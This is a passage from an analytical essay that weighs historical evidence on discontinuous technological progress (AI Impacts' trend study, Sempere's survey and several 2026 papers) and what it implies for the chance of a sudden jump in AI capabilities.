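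Rival teams also adopted the new methods and improved, which would not have happened after a one-off jump by a single team. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a review of the contest by Russakovsky and colleagues, lists an error of 27.0 percent for the Oxford group VGG in 2012. Two years later, VGG entered its own deep neural network and came second with 7.3 percent. At the 2011 pace, that improvement would have taken almost 15 years.

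The old pace is uncertain because it is based on a single yearly change between two contests. Yearly reductions in the error rate ranged from 16 to 47 percent after 2012, so 2011 may have just been a slow year. If the true earlier pace was 20 percent a year, AlexNet was only one year early, and the later pace was 1.8 times as fast instead of 4.5 times. An earlier contest, Pascal VOC, ran from 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, but its results are not on the same scale as ImageNet's.

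The results of AlexNet's rivals, as reported by AI Impacts, make it more likely that progress was slow before AlexNet. Without AlexNet, the lowest error rate would have fallen by at most 6 percent a year between 2010 and 2012. The ImageNet results are best explained by a lasting acceleration, but its size is quite uncertain.

### Brief advances in electronic components

Research on electronic components seems at first to suggest the opposite. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. They chose 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and tracked the level that only the best 1 percent of each year's products reached. They counted a year as an advance if this level rose more than 26 percent above its previous best, and grouped consecutive advance years into episodes.

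Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8 percent) lasted only one year. The share stayed between 72 and 83 percent when M'Hamdi and Jeong varied the threshold from about 12 percent to a doubling. They also examined 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On a logarithmic scale, the initial advance made up an average of 79.3 percent of the three-year improvement, compared with the 33 percent expected under steady growth.

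So large advances in components are usually over within a year, while Grace's observation suggests that a jump often starts a period of faster progress. Both findings can be true because M'Hamdi and Jeong compared gains with a fixed threshold instead of an earlier trend. If a component's annual improvement rose from 5 percent to 20 percent, its pace would have roughly quadrupled without any year counting as an advance.

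The time spans also differ. AI Impacts looked for changes in pace over decades or centuries, which a three-year period is too short to reveal. Suppose a component improves by 50% every ten years, then starts to do so every four years, with no progress between gains. Every episode lasts one year, and the first gain makes up all of the improvement over three years, but the long-run pace is 2.5 times as fast.

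Starting each period with an advance also raises the share of the first gain, even if advances come at random. If every year had a one-in-five chance of an advance, all advances were equally large, and nothing improved in other years, about 80 percent of episodes would last one year, and the first gain would make up about 81 percent of the three-year improvement. The study's actual figures are almost the same. The study is good evidence that progress in components is uneven, but its two main figures do not show that an advance makes another one less likely.

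M'Hamdi and Jeong tested the timing of advances more directly in a larger set of 204 capabilities. The intervals between advances looked different from chance when compared with some random patterns but not others. They also tried to forecast a capability's next advance from its own history. Adding twenty facts about the products and manufacturers on the market made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years tested.

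### When the next record comes

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studies the timing of records in nine areas, including superconductors, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI tasks, using data on more than 6.8 million attempts. It measures time in attempts instead of years, so a wait of 100 means 100 attempts in a row failed to beat the record.

In all nine areas, records came in bursts separated by long waits. If each attempt were a random draw from an unchanging pool, the hundredth attempt would have a one-in-100 chance of setting a record, and 1,000 attempts would produce seven or eight records. If every attempt instead had the same chance of setting a record, the number of records would grow in proportion to the number of attempts. The actual number of records grew faster than in the first case but slower than in the second.

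A long wait also tended to precede another long wait, and a recent record made another one soon more likely. Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which innovators sometimes start afresh and sometimes improve one part of the best existing solution. Each successful improvement moves the search on to a new part, where gains are easy again. Over short waits, the model gives approximately:

chance of no record in the next w attempts = Q / (Q + w)

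Here Q is the number of attempts since the last record. If Q is ten, there is an even chance that the next ten attempts will bring no record, and if Q is 1,000, the same is true of the next 1,000.

This partly supports Grace's suggestion that one advance is a sign of more to come. Yin and Wang counted every record equally, however small, so a burst of records need not mean a large gain. They also measured time in attempts rather than years. If a breakthrough draws many new teams into a field, records will come faster by the calendar even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. The difference in units also explains how records can cluster while most of the advances in components stand alone. Ten small improvements within one year count as ten records for Yin and Wang, but at most one advance year for M'Hamdi and Jeong.

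The model also predicts that bursts depend on whether others can see the best solution. Yin and Wang tested this in programming contests that kept entries secret for the first two days and then published them. The open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as the closed ones in the same amount of time. In contests that stayed closed, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly steady rate, while everyone else's chances fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

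Yin and Wang expect a similar divide in AI, where some organisations publish their models and others keep them private. If they are right, a breakthrough at a secretive company could raise that company's pace of progress while its rivals continue at the old pace.

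## How common large jumps are, and what that says about AI

AI Impacts found 88 substantial discontinuities in 38 trends, but an average trend had only one large robust discontinuity per thousand years. The first figure is a total, while the second is a rate that counts only large robust discontinuities. Jumps in AI therefore sound common if people apply the first figure and very rare if they apply the second.

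### Counts of jumps, trends and years

AI Impacts reported these totals.

| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53 percent) | 15 (39 percent) | 16 (42 percent) | 12 (32 percent) |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can be a jump in several trends, as the Pyramid of Djoser was. Grace pointed out that researchers can define as many similar trends as they like. The total number of events is therefore more interesting than the total number of discontinuities, which is more meaningful as a share of the trends checked.

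The share of trends also depends on how finely the researchers divided each area of technology. The 12 trends with a large robust discontinuity belong to nine of the 21 areas, or 43 percent. That is higher than the 32 percent of trends because several areas without such a jump, including particle accelerators, had three or more trends each. But three of the nine areas concern speed across the Atlantic, and if they count as one, the share is seven out of 19 areas, or 37 percent.

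Large robust discontinuities were rare in time. The average trend had about 0.001 of them a year, or a 0.1 percent chance in any given year. Yet they supplied an average of 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Both figures can hold because each of these jumps is worth at least a century of ordinary progress. Suppose a trend continues at its usual pace for 1,000 years and also has one jump worth 163 years. The jump's share of the total is:

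163 / (1,000 + 163) = 14 percent

The real trends varied a great deal around these averages. In trends with at least one large robust discontinuity, such jumps accounted for 38 percent of all progress.

The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. The 0.1 percent figure is the average of each trend's rate, so a 50-year trend counts as much as a 5,000-year one. Pooling the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02 percent, because a few trends contribute thousands of early years with poor data.

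### How AI Impacts chose its trends

AI Impacts wanted to know how easily it could find large jumps and in what situations they arise, not how often they occur in a well-defined class of trends. People suggested technologies they thought might have jumped, and the researchers then favoured the metrics that seemed most likely to show a jump. When the group described its methods, it had yet to fully investigate about fifty of the roughly ninety suggestions. It called the collection "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities, and it treats the frequencies it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

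Other features of the data probably made jumps look rarer. The researchers checked some trends for only a limited period, so they would have missed any jump outside it. For seven trends, they found so little data that they mostly asked whether one particular development was a plausible jump. None of the seven had a discontinuity, and excluding them raises the share of trends with a large robust discontinuity from 32 percent to 39 percent.

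The yearly rate may also be too low for modern technology. Eleven of the 14 large robust discontinuities came after 1850. If the 38 trends cover an average of 100 years each since then, the modern rate is 11 in 3,800 years of trend data, or about 0.3 percent a year for each trend. But the rate does not seem to be rising. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused a robust discontinuity of any size, seven happened by 1960.

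The 32 percent figure is therefore not a strict upper limit. It is still probably too high for a trend chosen at random, because the researchers started from technologies that people already suspected had jumped.

Even so, the results surprised Grace, who concluded in 2020 that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Early in the project, many suggested jumps had turned out to be smooth progress, and Grace had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed. Later suggestions were better, and the researchers also found many jumps where they weren't looking for them.

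The group also adopted more systematic methods and found many jumps that look unremarkable on a graph. Grace was less sure how much these matter. Some probably reflect the difficulty of fitting a curve. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had a discontinuity, compared with about half of the twenty trends that kept a consistent shape.

### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

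In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. Sempere took 50 technologies, including ceramics, condoms and radar, from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, then read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, to judge whether its history contained a discontinuity. Sempere found a discontinuity in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18. Sempere rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24 percent of the technologies.

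These judgements were much looser than AI Impacts' calculations. The spreadsheet behind the survey, *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020), gives a short reason for each. Petroleum counts as a big discontinuity because its use took off around 1850, and radar because its development was extremely fast during the Second World War. Neither reason involves a single record far ahead of its trend. Three of the 12 big discontinuities occurred when a technology first appeared: nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. AI Impacts would exclude such cases unless an older metric also jumped, as explosive power did with nuclear weapons.

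Sempere thought AI Impacts' standard was too strict, because it excluded jumps that probably happened but are poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after printing reached Europe. Sempere nevertheless assumed that a third of the 12 big discontinuities would prove large and robust on closer study. That makes four technologies out of 50, or 8 percent, which Sempere rounded to about 10 percent.

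A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study explained how the two projects fit together. Sempere had estimated that 24 percent of all technologies look like strong candidates for a jump. AI Impacts had started with strong candidates and found that 32 percent of them had a large robust jump. Multiplying the two shares implies that about 8 percent of all technologies had such a jump, which agrees with Sempere's overall estimate.

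The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Sempere's assumption of one third is already close to 32 percent. A more independent check comes from the eight of Sempere's 50 technologies that AI Impacts had investigated, three of which had large robust discontinuities. But Sempere calculated that if the true rate was 32 percent, two out of eight would be about as likely as three, so this sample is too small to estimate the rate with much confidence.

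Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Excluding printing, the first big discontinuity came after an average of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1 percent a year, but only for technologies that jump at some point. Multiplying this by the 10 percent chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity gives 0.1 percent a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

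Another way to estimate the rate is to count the years in which the other 38 technologies had no big jump. If those technologies had an average of 150 years each since 1750, the calculation is:

11 / (969 + 38 × 150) = 0.16 percent a year

Here 11 is the number of big discontinuities after printing, and 969 is the sum of the waits before them. If a third of these jumps were large and robust, the rate of such jumps is about 0.05 percent a year. These estimates are rough, but they imply that a large, robust jump is very unlikely in any particular year.

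The 2026 studies by M'Hamdi and Jeong and by Yin and Wang also did not start from a search for famous jumps. But neither expressed advances in years of prior progress, so their results cannot replace the 32 percent figure.

### The argument from history to AI

AI Impacts argued that because large jumps are rare in technology and AI resembles other technologies, a large jump in AI is unlikely unless there is a special reason to expect one. It made this argument before finishing the study, when it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, and it called the base rate "extremely low". That description still fits the yearly rate of large robust jumps, but not the finding that 53 percent of the chosen trends had at least one jump of ten years or more.

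Whether jumps are rare enough for the argument depends on the period considered. People who worry about a jump in AI usually mean one around the time AI reaches human ability, not at any point in the field's history. The table shows the chance of a large robust discontinuity within ten years, using different rates from the two projects.

| Rate | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent a year (AI Impacts, all trends) | 1 percent |
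| 0.2 percent a year (AI Impacts, trends with at least one such jump) | 2 percent |
| 1 percent a year (Sempere, technologies that jump at some point) | 10 percent |
| 1.4 percent per new record (AI Impacts), with four records a year | 43 percent |

The rate per record gives a far higher chance of a large jump because AI produces records so often. But that rate is a poor guide to AI, because many of the records that AI Impacts studied were years or decades apart. Frequent releases divide progress into smaller steps, as the four versions of AlphaGo did.

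The yearly rates also come mostly from fields much slower than AI. No single advance will achieve a century of progress in a field that doubles its performance every seven months, so even a yearly rate of 1 percent is too high for such a metric. The study supports the premise that century-long jumps are rare, but it gives no base rate for jumps of one or two years, which would be remarkable in a fast field.

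### Whether heavy investment makes progress smooth

Even if AI resembles other technologies, it is unclear which ones. Astral Codex Ten calls trading rival comparisons "reference class tennis". In its summary, Christiano compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers and ships, while Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers.

AI Impacts' data fit neither list well. Ships produced one of the ten large robust jumps, and the Wright brothers' first aircraft would not have been a substantial jump in speed even if it could have crossed the Atlantic.

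Christiano argued more generally in the 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky that new ideas can produce sudden progress in fields that few people work on, but that they usually have little effect on the world at first. As a technology becomes important, it attracts more money and people, and progress becomes steadier. Christiano thought Go had been open to a sudden advance because so little effort had gone into it, whereas deep learning already looked to him like an industry growing more and more predictably.

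AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason for expecting this. Suppose guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will then spend up to about a hundred times more to reach that speed. When they succeed, bullet speed may jump, but the better gun also costs buyers far more, so its value for money need not jump.

The history only partly fits Christiano's rule. Metrics close to a technology's main purpose had far fewer jumps than secondary features such as size, but there were few such metrics. Grace listed how effort affects jumps among the questions the project had not answered. Intercontinental missiles and nuclear weapons were also clearly large jumps in heavily funded fields.

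Christiano regarded the atomic bomb as close to the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. The United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and the project took only a few percent of its munitions budget. This spending explains which country could build the bomb first, but it also shows that a rich industry can produce an enormous jump in a technical metric.

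A sudden rise in spending could cause a jump in AI too. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* considered a secret American programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It would cost about $1 trillion, or 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects at the time of the survey. At the rate AI projects' computing power was then growing, a 10,000-fold increase would take slightly less than four years. The estimate covers the resources put into AI rather than its abilities, but it makes a ten-year jump from spending alone look unlikely.

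Smooth progress in Christiano's sense can still be very fast. Christiano predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one. Each year of the four-year doubling would bring about six years of progress at the old rate, so each year's output would arrive about five years earlier than that rate would predict from the previous year's. If output went straight from the old rate to doubling in one year, it would be 24 years early. If a four-year doubling had already set a new pace, a one-year doubling would be three years early. Christiano can therefore expect AI to transform the economy within a few years without expecting a ten-year jump.

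### Smooth graphs and sudden effects

Yudkowsky objected that people who like smooth graphs can find some metric that was smooth, but only after they know what happened. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, the result is a minor academic paper, but when it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The two steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, so the discontinuity is zero in both years.

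AI Impacts' researchers favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain jumps, so any bias in their choices probably made progress look less smooth. The hindsight objection is therefore fairly weak against their collection. It is stronger against forecasts, because nobody knows in advance which AI metric will track the effects people care about, and steady progress on the wrong metric offers little reassurance.

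Another commenter on Sempere's survey argued that researchers can make almost any advance look continuous with enough hindsight, and should instead ask whether it was sudden for the people it affected. The commenter's example was European ships, which may have improved gradually for European shipbuilders but not from the point of view of the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the survey had not used hindsight to smooth jumps away. For example, radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but progress was so fast that Sempere still counted it as a discontinuity. Sempere also mentioned that radar had made German submarines much less effective, but the survey did not systematically assess how sudden each advance seemed to outsiders.

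Yudkowsky also expects advanced AI to differ in kind from earlier technologies, and the main example is human evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step made little difference to the world, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceflight. AI might similarly improve for years without much effect and then cross a threshold.

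Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain in that neglected ability. AI companies try to make their systems useful, so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps. This argument is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a precedent, but it assumes that companies can recognise and measure the abilities that will matter most. Yudkowsky answered that training AI to be general does not guarantee that a nearly complete version will have nearly the full effect.

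AI Impacts considered several other special reasons to expect a jump and found none of them convincing:

- **A single algorithm.** Intelligence might depend on one simple idea that somebody discovers all at once. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps have still been rare.
- **Cheap copies.** Once one advanced AI exists, its developers can run a huge number of copies. The same is true of a new audio player, which causes no jump because it replaces slightly worse players that already run on the same machines. Copying can enlarge the effect of a jump but does not create one.
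- **Self-improvement.** AI that improves AI could speed up its own development. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast enough to dominate. It agreed that a fast enough loop would feel much like a discontinuity, even though each step would be only slightly quicker than the last.

The reply about self-improvement is the least reassuring of the three. Historical cases in which people did all the research are weak evidence about a technology that can take over some of its own research. AI Impacts said that a quantitative model pointing to very fast growth could change its mind.

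A more recent criticism concerns trend lines in general rather than this collection of jumps. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that steady lines often continue for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows what an AI system will be able to do when the line reaches a given height. For example, nobody could work out in advance how well a system with a given perplexity score would play chess. If this is right, the absence of jumps in a metric doesn't rule out sudden effects. The argument doesn't make a jump more likely either, because it only supports uncertainty about what a system can do at any point on the line.

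### What two AI trends can add

Chess ratings and ImageNet error are direct evidence about AI, but two trends without a jump are not surprising. If they were ordinary members of AI Impacts' collection, each would have a 68 percent chance of containing no large robust discontinuity. The chance that neither contained one would be:

0.68 × 0.68 = 46 percent

For substantial discontinuities of any kind, the chance is 0.47 × 0.47, or 22 percent. Even trends as prone to jumps as the rest of the collection would therefore often produce the result AI Impacts found.

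This calculation assumes that the AI trends cover as much time as the others, but together they cover only about 36 years. At the ordinary rate of 0.1 percent a year, there is a 96 percent chance of seeing no large robust discontinuity in that period. At ten times that rate, the chance is still 70 percent. Seeing none is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at the ordinary rate as at the higher one. Researchers would need about twenty AI trends as long as the chess one to have an even chance of seeing at least one large robust discontinuity at the ordinary rate.

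Newer metrics do little to change this. Epoch AI's capabilities index goes back only to March 2022, and METR's task lengths only to 2019. The two series are not independent, because they include many of the same models. Series this short are better suited to detecting a change of pace, which can show up within a few years.
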